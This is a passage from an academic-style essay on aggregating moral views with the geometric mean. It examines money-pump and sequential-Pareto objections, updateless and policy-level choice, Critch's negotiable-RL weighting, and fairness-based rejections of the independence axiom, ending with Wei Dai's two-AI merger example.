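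Foresight reduces this loss but doesn't prevent it. A sophisticated agent who knows that two tosses at 0.05 are coming still buys both, because the 0.4 she foresees is better than the 0.3 she has. But if she knows that five offers at 39% are coming, she buys only one toss, because buying two would reduce the expected value on each view to about 0.19, which is worse than keeping A.

In this example, then, foresight limits her total loss to 40%. The limit depends on how unequal the outcomes are. If A and B gave the views 0.99 and 0.01, she would pay up to 80%. If one view gets nothing, she will pay almost any amount. Suppose the donor can't divide her 100 dollars, so she uses her 60/40 chance device, and it picks humans, which scores zero. Even if she had foreseen the offer, she would then give up 99 dollars to run the device again with the last one, because that scores 0.51.

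### Two choices that leave both views worse off

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes a simpler case in which nobody sells anything. He writes about people and prioritarianism instead of moral views and the geometric mean, but the same argument applies. In a numerical version, an agent has equal credence in two views, and a fair coin decides which of two choices she faces. On heads she chooses between (1, 1) and (1.8, 0.5), and on tails between (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.8).

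The unequal option scores √0.9, or about 0.95, whichever way the coin lands, so the agent always takes (1, 1). Before the toss, her four possible plans compare as follows.

| On heads | On tails | First view expects | Second view expects | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.8, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.8) | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| (1.8, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.8) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

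She carries out the plan in the top row if she chooses node by node. That plan has the lowest score of the four under her own rule, and the plan in the bottom row has a higher expected value on both views.

Gustafsson proves that the same thing can happen with any function that rises ever more slowly, so replacing the logarithm with another such function would not help. For any such function, some loss from a starting level of 1 outweighs a slightly larger gain from the same level. The agent therefore refuses to take that loss from one view to give the other the gain. But if each view is equally likely to be the winner, both expect to profit from a policy of accepting. Which trades the agent refuses depends on the function. An agent who added up square roots would accept (1.8, 0.5) but refuse (1.55, 0.5), and each view would forgo an expected gain of 0.025. The credences don't have to be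 equal. At 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric mean ranks (1, 1) above both (1.5, 0.54) and (0.7, 1.7), although an even chance of the two gives the views expected levels of 1.1 and 1.12.

Sophistication doesn't help here, because each choice is final and involves no risk. A naive agent starts the plan in the bottom row but abandons it when the coin lands. A sophisticated agent knows from the start that she would abandon it, so she would give up almost 0.15 of each view's satisfaction to bind herself to the better plan. If she gives up 0.14, each view's expected satisfaction is 1.01, and she follows the same plan she could have followed without giving up anything.

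She would also give up the same amount to avoid learning how the coin landed. If she has to choose between the equal option and the unequal one without knowing which unequal option it is, the unequal one gives each view an expected 1.15, and she takes it. If someone tells her the result first, she takes (1, 1), so the free information makes both views worse off in expectation. An agent who satisfies independence has no reason to avoid free information about chance, because she can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it. Picking the best option after each possible message therefore scores at least as well on average.

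Gustafsson's case allows only two options at each choice, but an agent who maximizes the geometric mean will often want a lottery. If she can randomize after the coin lands on heads, her best option is a 3/8 chance of (1.8, 0.5) and otherwise (1, 1). The expected value is then 1.3 on the first view and about 0.81 on the second, for a score of 1.03. If she does the equivalent on tails, the expected value before the coin toss is about 1.06 on each view. Randomizing reduces the loss per view from 0.15 to about 0.09.

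### Losing without an exploiter

Losses of this kind can arise in ordinary charitable giving. Suppose a foundation will double all gifts to one of the donor's two causes. It is equally likely to pick either and will announce its choice before she gives. The split that maximizes the geometric mean doesn't depend on how much good a dollar does, so she gives 60 to humans and 40 to animals whichever cause the foundation picks. The human view gets 120 or 60, an average of 90, and the animal view gets 40 or 80, an average of 60.

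If she had instead given everything to whichever cause the foundation doubled, the expected value would have been 100 under each view. Before the announcement, this plan scores 100 under her rule, while waiting and then splitting the money scores 76.5. A sophisticated donor would therefore pay up to 23 dollars to commit herself to the plan in advance.

This example is more troubling for the geometric mean than the one in which a stranger sells coin tosses, because the donor is only dividing her budget in proportion to credence, which is what makes the rule attractive. The same kind of loss occurs whenever chance affects how much good a dollar does for one cause compared with the other. Instead of splitting 60/40 every time, the donor could do better by both views if she gave less to the human cause in outcomes where a dollar does relatively little for it, and more in outcomes where a dollar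 does relatively more.

If one unit on each view's scale counts equally, a donor who maximizes the weighted sum gives everything to whichever cause the foundation doubles. When the foundation doubles gifts to humans, a dollar for humans adds 1.2 to the sum, compared with 0.4 for animals. When it doubles gifts to animals, a dollar for animals adds 0.8, compared with 0.6 for humans. The expected value is then 100 on each view's scale.

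With other exchange rates she might favour one cause throughout, but she would never follow a plan when another gave every view more. A plan's weighted sum is the probability-weighted average of the sums of its possible results, so by picking the highest sum at each choice, she also gets the highest sum for the whole plan. A plan that gave every view more would have an even higher sum, so no such plan can exist.

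Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a result in the other direction about rules a group might use to choose among possible allocations of utility. If a rule never picks an allocation when another is better for everyone, and also satisfies a linearity condition, it must be utilitarian. Linearity means, in effect, that the group gets the same expected result whether it decides before or after chance settles which allocations are possible. The geometric mean meets the first condition but, as the matching gift shows, not the second.

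The argument for the weighted sum works only if the weights stay fixed. If the agent rescales each view's ratings to the same range at every choice, the weights change. In the two-choice case with equal credences, the equal and unequal options then tie on both heads and tails, so she may take (1, 1) both times, with the same loss to both views. To rule this out, she would have to set the weights once and keep them.

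Satisfying independence isn't enough to prevent the loss either. The ex post rule satisfies the axiom, but it also picks (1, 1) on both heads and tails, and it divides the doubled gift 60/40. An agent who follows it won't pay to bind herself, because from the start it ranks highest the plan of taking (1, 1) however the coin lands. She avoids the fees, but the expected value is still lower on both views than it could have been.

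The usual argument for the ex ante approach is that it respects unanimity and the ex post approach does not. But it does so only for single choices, and Gustafsson sees no good reason to demand that single choices respect unanimity but not that plans do. For the geometric mean, this removes much of the ex ante rule's advantage if the agent chooses node by node.

### Which assumption can a defender reject?

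A defender of the geometric mean could say that these situations are too rare, or the losses too small, to matter. Gustafsson considers both points irrelevant because he thinks paying even a single cent for nothing shows that the preferences are irrational. Someone who disagrees with him about that could still worry, because matching gifts are common and, in the example, the animal view gets 40% less than it could expect from the other plan.

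A defender could also distinguish between paying for nothing and missing a benefit. The donor who splits the doubled gift pays nobody, and Gustafsson agrees that missing a sure benefit need not be irrational. He imagines an infinite series of offers in which someone can stop at any point and keep what she has gained so far, but must give it all back and pay a penalty if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she would have had more by stopping one offer later, so even an agent with impeccable preferences misses out. But that happens because there is no last offer and so no best place to stop. The donor has a best plan available to her, and her own rule ranks it first. If someone charges her for committing to it, she is paying for what she could have had for free.

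Another reply is that the better plan was never available, since the agent can't make her later self carry it out. Gustafsson answers that the only obstacle is the way she chooses, which is what the argument is meant to test. It would be different if something outside her control stood in the way. He also considers the objection that nobody can intend to do what she knows she will not do. He thinks such an intention may be irrational but is still possible.

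A defender can also question the timing of the complaint. After the coin has landed on heads, (1, 1) is better than (1.8, 0.5) according to the second view, and the agent herself ranks it higher. Only a comparison made before the toss shows that both views lose. The defender might ask why expectations from before the toss should count against the rule if they no longer matter once the coin has landed. Gustafsson replies that they matter when the agent has them. Before the toss, she can see that her rule will lead her to lower every view's expectation, and this gives her a reason to object to it then. This seems right, especially since she would give something up to stop herself from following the rule.

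She could accept the losses for the sake of treating the views fairly at each choice. But that is hard to defend when every view she gives any credence to would prefer the other plan.

This leaves decision-tree separability. An agent who rejects it can let a choice depend on what would have happened if chance had gone the other way. She can keep A after the coin picks it, because B had an equal chance, and she can give everything to the doubled cause, because she would have done the same for the other one. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a LessWrong post that restates Garrabrant's ideas, likewise concludes that to avoid Dutch books, another name for such schemes, the agent has to keep track of which randomized strategy she is carrying out instead of treating each decision in isolation. That amounts to resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects because he thinks branches that chance has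 already ruled out shouldn't affect her choices.

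## Does choosing a whole policy in advance prevent exploitation?

A resolute agent applies the geometric mean to complete plans instead of single decisions. Writers on LessWrong call this "updateless", because the agent doesn't re-evaluate her options when she learns the outcome of a chance event. Garrabrant defends this approach with a story about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have to choose a city to live in.

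### The couple's fallback

Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will find out next week, and they think there is an 80% chance of an offer. The following numbers are consistent with these preferences.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
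| Boston | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The couple give equal weight to each other's wishes, so the product ranks the cities in the same order as the geometric mean. If California were not an option, they would choose Boston over Atlanta.

While the job is still possible, they need a plan with a fallback. If the fallback is Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a product of 0.197. If it is Boston, they expect 0.2 and 0.86, for a product of 0.172, so they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants, so Alice's preference decides the fallback. If they have to name one city, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above one in nine.

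Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple who chose node by node would accept, because Boston scores higher than Atlanta once California is no longer possible. They would then have paid for a plan, California or else Boston, that they could have had for free. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they judge the switch from the point at which they made their plan, and from there it lowers the score. Bob would still be happier in Boston, but he accepted Atlanta as the fallback in exchange for an 80% chance of California.

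Garrabrant doesn't require the couple to have made the plan. Suppose they accept the California job without thinking about a fallback, and then the employer's money disappears. They can ask what they would have planned if they had considered this possibility, and move to Atlanta anyway.

### The exchange rates inside a plan

The couple's refusal follows from the result that the option with the highest geometric mean also has the highest weighted sum at certain exchange rates. The result applies to plans as well, because the agent can always hold a lottery between two plans at the outset and follow the winner to the end. Let π* be the plan with the highest geometric mean, let uᵢ* be the satisfaction that view i expects from π* when the agent makes the plan, and let wᵢ be pᵢ/uᵢ*. Then π* maximizes

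w₁u₁(π) + w₂u₂(π) + … + wₙuₙ(π).

The inequality that guarantees each view its share of a budget also implies that no plan's sum can exceed 1, and π* reaches 1. The weights stay fixed once she has chosen the plan, so at every point she might reach, the rest of π* must have the highest weighted sum attainable from there. If another continuation had a higher one, she could have put it in the plan and raised the total above 1. After choosing the plan, she therefore acts as a weighted-sum maximizer would, with exchange rates set by maximizing the product. Like any agent with fixed weights, she never follows a plan when another would give every view more.

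The couple's weights are 0.5/0.24 for Alice and 0.5/0.82 for Bob. Doubling both doesn't change their choices and gives about 4.2 and 1.2. The weighted sums are then 2.05 for California, 1.79 for Atlanta and 1.20 for Boston, so the couple should take California if they can get it and otherwise Atlanta, which is their plan. If California had never been possible and they could use a lottery, the best plan would be a one-in-four chance of Atlanta and otherwise Boston. Each of them would expect 0.25, so their weights would be equal.

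In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves a related result for two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. He assumes the machine can randomize between policies before it starts. A policy is then Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy is better for both parties, exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. When the parties agree about the facts, the weights never change. So an agent who avoids dominated plans behaves like a weighted-sum maximizer, whatever rule she used to choose her plan.

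The geometric mean still matters because it sets the weights without a common unit. It also guarantees each view at least a fraction of what its favourite plan would have given it, with the fraction equal to the view's credence. Alice could have had 0.4 by insisting on Atlanta in every case, and the couple's plan gives her 0.24, or 60% of that. The guarantee applies to what she expects when they make the plan and doesn't cover every result that could follow.

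### When every option ties

When the donor divides her 100 dollars, the best plan gives the views satisfactions of 60 and 40. The weights are 0.6/60 and 0.4/40, both 0.01, so each dollar adds 0.01 to the weighted sum whichever cause receives it, and every split has a sum of 1. She cannot work out from the weights that she should give 60 dollars to humans and 40 to animals, so she has to remember the split.

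The same happens when she has a court case pending. Her best instruction is 20 for humans and 80 for animals. The expected satisfactions of the two views are then 60 and 40, so the weights are again equal. If she wins the case and remembers only the weights, she has no reason to prefer that instruction to any other, including one that gives humans everything.

Forgetting the split would not make her exploitable. She would not pay the lawyer for a sealed instruction or the court for a revision, because the fee would lower the weighted sum and the change would not raise it. The agent who tosses a coin between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is safe for the same reason. Once she has the weights, the two results have the same weighted sum, so she won't pay for another toss. But an agent who relies only on the weights loses the proportional division that made the geometric mean attractive.

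Critch recognizes that weights can identify a flat stretch of the frontier of attainable results without identifying a point on it, and he suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. Suppose x dollars give the donor's views a satisfaction of x − 0.0001x², so that 100 dollars are worth 99 instead of 100. The best split is still within 10 cents of 60/40, and the weights now single it out, but the two weights differ by only 0.4%. The sum would be highest at 50/50 if the weights were equal, and near 75/25 if they differed by 1%. Remembering the weights that precisely is no easier than remembering the split.

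Money can flatten the frontier too. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, when two people have enough money to pay each other for any change, Nash's solution is to choose the option with the largest total surplus and divide the surplus equally. Fixed weights would select the right city for such a couple but wouldn't determine who pays whom. Garrabrant assumes that Alice and Bob can't compensate each other efficiently for a decision this large.

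### Why should past expectations count?

Choosing a whole policy in advance requires a starting point from which to compare plans. Gustafsson asks why any past moment should have special ethical significance, since a decision tree starts only where someone began to draw it.

The choice of starting point can change what the couple should do. Suppose that a month before the California news, Alice had an even chance of getting a job in Denver, worth 1 to her and 0.1 to Bob, and that Bob would apply to California only if she didn't get it. She didn't. If the couple compare plans from before they knew this, Alice's chance at the Denver job also counts. With Boston as the last resort, Alice's expected value was 0.6 and Bob's was 0.48, for a product of 0.288. With Atlanta, the values were 0.62 and 0.46, for a product of 0.285. So they should now move to Boston, although they should move to Atlanta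 if they compare plans from a month later.

Either starting point protects them from exploitation as long as they keep to it. If they make a new plan after each piece of news, they are back to choosing node by node. The objection is therefore that they need a reason for treating one date as the right starting point, and the need to avoid losses doesn't provide one.

Gustafsson considers having an agent choose a plan from the standpoint of the first choice she ever faces, which works for one agent but not for several. In his two-choice case, one person might face the choice after heads and another the choice after tails. If each plans from her own first choice, both take the equal option, and together they carry out the plan that gives everyone a lower expectation. Two donors with the same credences in moral views could likewise leave all of those views with a lower expectation, which they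 would avoid if they used the same fixed exchange rates from the beginning.

He also considers starting from the beginning of time, so that all agents use the same point. He doubts this makes sense for people who might never have existed, because they may have no level of well-being in histories where they don't exist. This doubt is less serious for moral views, since a theory can assign a value to a history in which nobody believes it. But the agent would need credences and probabilities for a time before she existed, and it is hard to say what those should be.

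Gustafsson's other main objection is that the resolute agent gives up the priorities she claims to have. In the two-choice case, once the coin has landed on heads, she takes (1.8, 0.5) over (1, 1), even though both results are certain and the geometric mean favours (1, 1). He sees no good reason for her to consult expectations from before the toss. Likewise, a donor who chooses a whole policy in advance gives everything to whichever cause a foundation doubles. She never divides her money 60/40, although that division was the rule's original appeal.

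*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers one possible answer. It describes such choices as something like "cooperating with your past self". On this account, the agent keeps A after the toss for much the same reason that people keep agreements. This is plausible when she actually made a plan, but less so in Garrabrant's extended version of the story, where the couple follow a plan they never made and so have no past decision to cooperate with.

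Another possible answer is that an agent with fixed weights can ignore the branches that chance has ruled out. At each point she picks whichever available option has the highest weighted sum, so, apart from ties, she satisfies decision-tree separability relative to those weights. Gustafsson could reply that the weights themselves depend on the past. Another couple with exactly the same feelings about Atlanta and Boston, but who never had a chance of California, should choose Boston, while Alice and Bob should choose Atlanta. A defender of the weighted sum who believes in real exchange rates between moral views can say that she keeps her weights because they describe how much the views' values matter. A defender of the product can't give that explanation. She keeps her weights because she chose a plan with them, and because changing them would expose her to losses.

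### Options she did not foresee

A plan covers only what the agent thought of when she made it. Suppose the donor hears of a new human charity that does 1% more good per dollar than the old one. If she applies her existing weights, a dollar adds 0.0101 through the new charity and 0.01 through the animal charity, so she gives all her money to the new charity. If she makes a new plan, humans get 60 dollars and animals 40, as before.

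Garrabrant's test is to ask what she would have planned if she had considered that a new charity might appear. Say she would have given it a 1% chance. The best plan then gives humans everything if the new charity appears, and makes up for this by giving animals about 41 cents more if it doesn't. So the test supports the old weights. But she never thought of the new charity, so she would not have given animals the extra 41 cents if it hadn't appeared. Animals would lose 40 dollars under a bargain that never had any chance of benefiting them.

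The mathematics doesn't determine what to do after a complete surprise. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that, for a single decision-maker, an optimal policy can do anything at a point that has probability zero, because nothing that happens there affects the policy's expected value. An agent who reaches such a point must either imagine a probability she should have given it or start again.

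*Geometric UDT*, a LessWrong post, takes a related approach to agents who are unsure which starting beliefs to use. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. The post divides the agent's starting beliefs into hypotheses and treats these as the bargainers. The zero point is what each hypothesis would get if the agent responded to new information at every step, as in node-by-node choice. The agent picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that point.

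With this zero point for moral views, planning ahead would leave no view worse off in expectation than choosing node by node. In the matching gift example, the zero point is 90 for the human view and 60 for the animal view. If the donor keeps her credences as exponents, she gives humans everything when the foundation doubles gifts to humans. When it doubles gifts to animals, she gives animals 84 dollars and humans 16. The expected value is then 108 for the human view and 84 for the animal view, instead of 100 for each with the usual zero point.

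The approach fails when two of the bargainers want exactly opposite things. Anything that helps one harms the other, so a policy that leaves neither below its zero point gives both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero for every such policy, so the rule is indifferent between them, even if all the other bargainers could gain. The discussion of *Geometric UDT* acknowledges this problem and raises the possibility of ignoring the opposed pair. An agent with even a tiny credence in both a moral view and its exact opposite would have the same problem.

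### When credences change

A donor who planned with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 may later read a persuasive book and change her mind. Critch's main result is about two parties who disagree about the facts, but it also helps explain how her plan should handle such a change.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between two people. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second arrangement, which is in effect a bet.

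A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this arrangement. If one person's weight is above two-thirds, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if both weights are between one-third and two-thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half. In the borderline cases, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but Critch finds that at least one person still expects less than 27.

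He proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead maximize, at each point,

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(u₂).

Here P₁ and E₁ are the probability and expectation according to the first party's beliefs, and P₂ and E₂ are the second party's. Each probability takes the machine's own actions as given. A party whose beliefs predicted the observations better gains weight. With equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies one person's weight by 0.9 and the other's by 0.1, so the first person gets the whole cake. If both parties assign the same probabilities to everything, their weights are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. This is true of Alice and Bob, who agree about the chance of California.

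Critch observes that the formula has the same form as Bayesian updating. One can treat the weights as probabilities about an imaginary variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. He calls the variable a fiction, and notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. For someone who is uncertain about morality, though, the question of which utility function is correct isn't a fiction. She needs to decide whether her observations are evidence about the answer.

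Suppose the donor is about to read a book about the moral status of animals. The book has a 75% chance of convincing her if the animal view is correct and a 25% chance if the human view is correct. Her credence in the animal view will rise from 0.4 to about 0.67 if the book convinces her, and fall to about 0.18 if it doesn't.

Her own overall probability of being convinced is 45%. If she uses this to calculate both views' expectations, the weights stay at 0.01 each whatever happens, and her plan wrongly gives her no reason to favour animals after the book has convinced her. She can instead calculate each view's expectation using the probabilities that hold if that view is correct. The best plan is then to give everything to the view that the book supports, which gives each view an expectation of 75. If she waited and split the money by her new credences, the expectation would be about 70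 for the human view and about 55 for the animal view.

Under this method, the book changes the weights as it changes the donor's credences. Each weight starts as pᵢ/uᵢ* and is multiplied by the chance of her observation if view i is correct. By Bayes' rule, the result is proportional to her new credence divided by uᵢ*. So policy-level choice can allow for moral learning, at least when she can anticipate what she might learn. But it treats learning as a bet between the views, and the proportional split disappears here too.

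The method makes sense only when an observation bears on which moral view is correct. A view should not gain weight when it rains just because its defenders predicted rain. Critch and Russell say that a contract of this kind between people works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. The donor must likewise be willing to leave a view with no weight because of a single book.

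### How much should one plan include?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a problem that doesn't involve chance events. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die and, separately, whether to spend a million dollars on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. The table gives the utilitarian rating first and the common-sense rating second.

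| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian view slightly favours killing the one but gives far more weight to preventing extinction. The common-sense view slightly favours helping homeless people but gives far more weight to not killing. If Jenny considers each choice separately and sets each view's zero at the worse option, she maximises the geometric mean by tossing a fair coin both times. Each of the four combinations then has a one-in-four chance, and each view's expected rating is 0. Both views rate one of those combinations, killing someone and neglecting extinction, at −9.

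If she treats both choices as one decision, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, for a rating of 9 on each view. She thereby follows each view on the choice that is more important on that view. With the zeros at −10, each view's satisfaction is 19, compared with 10 for the two coin tosses.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle Jenny should consider all the choices of her life together, but nobody can do that, and they think any smaller grouping would be arbitrary. The weighted sum avoids the problem if its exchange rates are fixed and, on each view, the value of one choice doesn't depend on the others. If one unit counts equally on both scales, killing the one person adds 1 and subtracts 19 whatever Jenny does with the money, so she can decide about it separately.

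Kaczmarek and colleagues, citing unpublished work by Lloyd, note that a weighted sum doesn't avoid exploitation if it rescales the views in each decision. If Jenny gives both views the same range in each of her two choices, the options tie both times, so she may end up with any of the four combinations.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness with a principle they call decisionism, which they base on an idea of Brian Hedden's. Under this principle, Jenny's options in a situation are the plans she can decide on then. She can't decide now how to act for the rest of her life, but she can easily decide on any of the four combinations. She should therefore treat the two choices as one and pick the combination that both views rate at 9. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what being able to decide on a plan involves.

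The principle isn't arbitrary, and it gives the right answer when Jenny knows about both choices. But it makes what she should do depend on how far ahead she can think, so a better planner with the same credences and opportunities might have to act differently. That seems acceptable, since people generally expect more foresight from those who are capable of it. A more serious limitation is that decisionism doesn't cover choices she can't foresee. If she learns about the million dollars only after making the first choice, she will have tossed a coin over a killing that mattered intensely on one view and hardly at all on the other.

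Decisionism also requires Jenny to be resolute, because it determines which choices belong in her plan but doesn't ensure that she carries the plan out. Suppose she lets the two die on Monday, intending to spend the money on extinction risk on Tuesday. If she applies the principle again on Tuesday, when only the donation is left to decide, she will toss a coin between the two causes. The expected value would then be 9.5 on the common-sense view and −0.5 on the utilitarian view. Monday's choice would have gone against the utilitarian view in return for only a half chance of the planned donation.

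The weights let an agent do this without planning her whole life. In the joint decision, each view's weight is 0.5/19, and with these weights Jenny can make the two choices one at a time, in either order, and reach the same result. An agent could roughly estimate how well each view would do over her lifetime under a good plan, divide her credence in each view by its estimate, and use the resulting weights from then on. If the estimates were poor, some views would get less than they should, but nobody could exploit her as long as she kept the weights fixed. Exact ties would be rare over many varied decisions, so she would seldom need to remember a particular split. A donor using this method would give all her money to humans in some years and all of it to animals in others, depending on where it did the most good by her weights.

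## Is independence the right requirement for combining moral views?

An agent who chooses a plan once and keeps its weights can maximize the geometric mean without exposing herself to money pumps, so violating independence need not be self-defeating. Independence might still be correct, because when a coin lands heads, whatever would have followed tails never happens, and it is hard to see how it could affect the value of what does happen. People who reject this reasoning usually appeal to fairness.

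### One prize and two claimants

Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) gave the standard example in reply to Harsanyi's theorem. As Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) retells it, a government has one indivisible good to give away and two identical citizens who want it. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a fair coin. Since the government weighs the citizens' interests equally, it considers it equally good for either of them to get the good. Independence then implies that the toss is as good as giving the good to the first citizen outright. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

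Suppose a government can give a good to either of two citizens or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If having the good is worth 1 to a citizen and not having it is worth 0, the geometric mean is 0.5 for the toss and 0 for either outright gift. The weighted sum, with equal weights, is 0.5 for all three policies. Defenders of the weighted sum can point out that exactly one citizen gets the good under every policy, so the toss improves nobody's final position. They disagree with those who favor the toss about whether only final positions matter.

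The economist Mark Machina turned the example into a family story in 1989. A mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. Machina expects her to refuse, because Benjamin has had his chance.

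An agent who applied the geometric mean separately at each node would grant Benjamin's request, and every later one. The mother refuses because the coin toss already gave each child a chance. Her refusal violates decision-tree separability, since a mother with the same treat and the same children who had not yet tossed a coin ought to act differently. But her refusal doesn't seem irrational. At least for choices between people, separability is less obvious than the money pump arguments require.

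Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. He doubted that lotteries make a society fairer, and according to Epstein and Segal, he argued that giving artificial randomization a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. He added that even if chances did matter, a further lottery would be unnecessary, because birth can be seen as a great lottery that already gave everyone an equal chance of being either person.

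If an earlier toss can make a new one unnecessary, the mother has to explain why the lottery of birth doesn't count as an earlier toss. She could say that nobody took part in it, because Benjamin did not exist before he was born and so never had a chance of being Abigail. That seems a good answer, but it shows that anyone who cares about past chances has to explain which ones count. An agent who chooses a whole policy in advance has the same problem when choosing a starting point.

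### Rules that favour the toss

Epstein and Segal asked what form a society's rule must take if the society values fair chances. They kept most of Harsanyi's assumptions. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and society's ranking is continuous. If nobody ranks the first of two lotteries below the second, society doesn't either, and if somebody also strictly prefers the first, so does society. They replaced independence with two other conditions.

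One condition is a preference for randomizing, which conflicts with independence. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but at least one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, society prefers an even chance of the two to either one. The other condition, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, swapping their probabilities in a mixture makes no difference. In Diamond's example, a draw that gives the first citizen a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance is as good as the reverse. A society that preferred one of these draws would be favouring one citizen despite having judged their claims equal.

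They proved that a society meets all these conditions exactly when it maximizes a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning a sum of terms such as u₁, u₁² and u₁u₂, each multiplied by a constant. The function must increase with each person's expected utility, and whenever two different sets of expected utilities are equally good, the point halfway between them must be better.

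The product u₁u₂ is such a function when both satisfactions are positive. When an agent has equal credence in two views, the geometric mean ranks options as this product does, so it is one of Epstein and Segal's rules. Another is u₁ + u₂ − (u₁ − u₂)²/4, which scores an outright gift at 0.75 and a fair toss at 1. Unlike the product, it needs a common scale, because it depends on the difference between the two people's satisfactions.

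The geometric mean violates mixture symmetry when the two views have different credences. The donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 scores both giving everything to humans and giving everything to animals at zero, so she is indifferent between them. Mixture symmetry then requires two devices to be equally good, one that picks humans with probability 0.6 and one that picks them with probability 0.4. But the first scores 51.0 and the second scores 47.0. The geometric mean also violates the condition with three equally credible views, because the product then has three factors and is no longer quadratic.

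This doesn't seem a serious fault in a rule for moral views. The donor is indifferent between the two extremes because each leaves one view with nothing, not because of a judgement that the views have equal claims. Epstein and Segal themselves warn against pushing symmetry too far. Suppose we also required that swapping the probabilities of two equally good lotteries make no difference when the mixture includes a third, equally good lottery. If the third lottery were the same as the second, every mixture of the first two would have to be equally good, and tossing a coin would have no value.

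In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest an explanation for the preference for tossing a coin: chances of a good have diminishing marginal value. A half-chance is then worth more than half as much as getting the good for certain, so two half-chances are worth more together than one certainty and no chance. They claim only that such a preference is rationally permissible, not that everyone should have it.

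The geometric mean treats chances in a similar way, because it takes the logarithm of each view's expectation. Raising a view's chance of receiving the whole budget from 10% to 20% counts for as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. But Bradley and Stefánsson suppose that, for the claimants themselves, a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. A moral view that ranks lotteries by expected utility values a half-chance of the budget at exactly half the value of the whole budget. With the geometric mean, then, only the agent gives chances diminishing value, and she needs a reason for this that does not come from her moral views.

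The reason matters when judging her choices over time. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define their ends, the usual argument, which points to sequences of choices that end badly, cannot show that they are irrational. The mother fits this description, because giving each child a chance is one of her aims. It is less clear that the donor does, because she wants to do what is right, and chances seem to matter to her mainly as a means to that.

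### Two machines and a coin

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, described a case on the SL4 mailing list that does not depend on fairness. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

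The two AIs consider replacing themselves with a single new one. If the new AI maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, however small the difference. Suppose it would succeed with probability 0.95 at making paperclips and 0.94 at making staples. The sum is 0.95 for paperclips, 0.94 for staples and 0.945 for a fair coin toss between them, so the new AI makes paperclips. If the staple maximizer knows these numbers in advance, it will refuse to merge. Both AIs could accept a new AI that tossed the coin. The geometric mean of their utilities is about 0.47 for the toss and 0 for either goal alone. But an expected utility maximizer never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be able to agree only on a successor that standard decision theory considers irrational.

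When Dai repeated the example under Garrabrant's post on the independence axiom, another reader proposed that the AIs toss a coin they both trust before building anything, and then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. Their prospects are the same as before, and the new AI satisfies every axiom. A third reader asked why the chances should be even, since an AI with a 30% chance of winning a war should accept anything better than 30%. This question concerns zero points and weights, and the proposal also works with a weighted coin.

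The proposal shows that nobody has to build a machine that violates independence. But the two AIs' joint choice still violates it, since they prefer the toss to either of its results. Dai's example also depends heavily on its thresholds, which make the universe as indivisible as Diamond's good. If each AI's utility were proportional to its share of the universe, the two could divide it.

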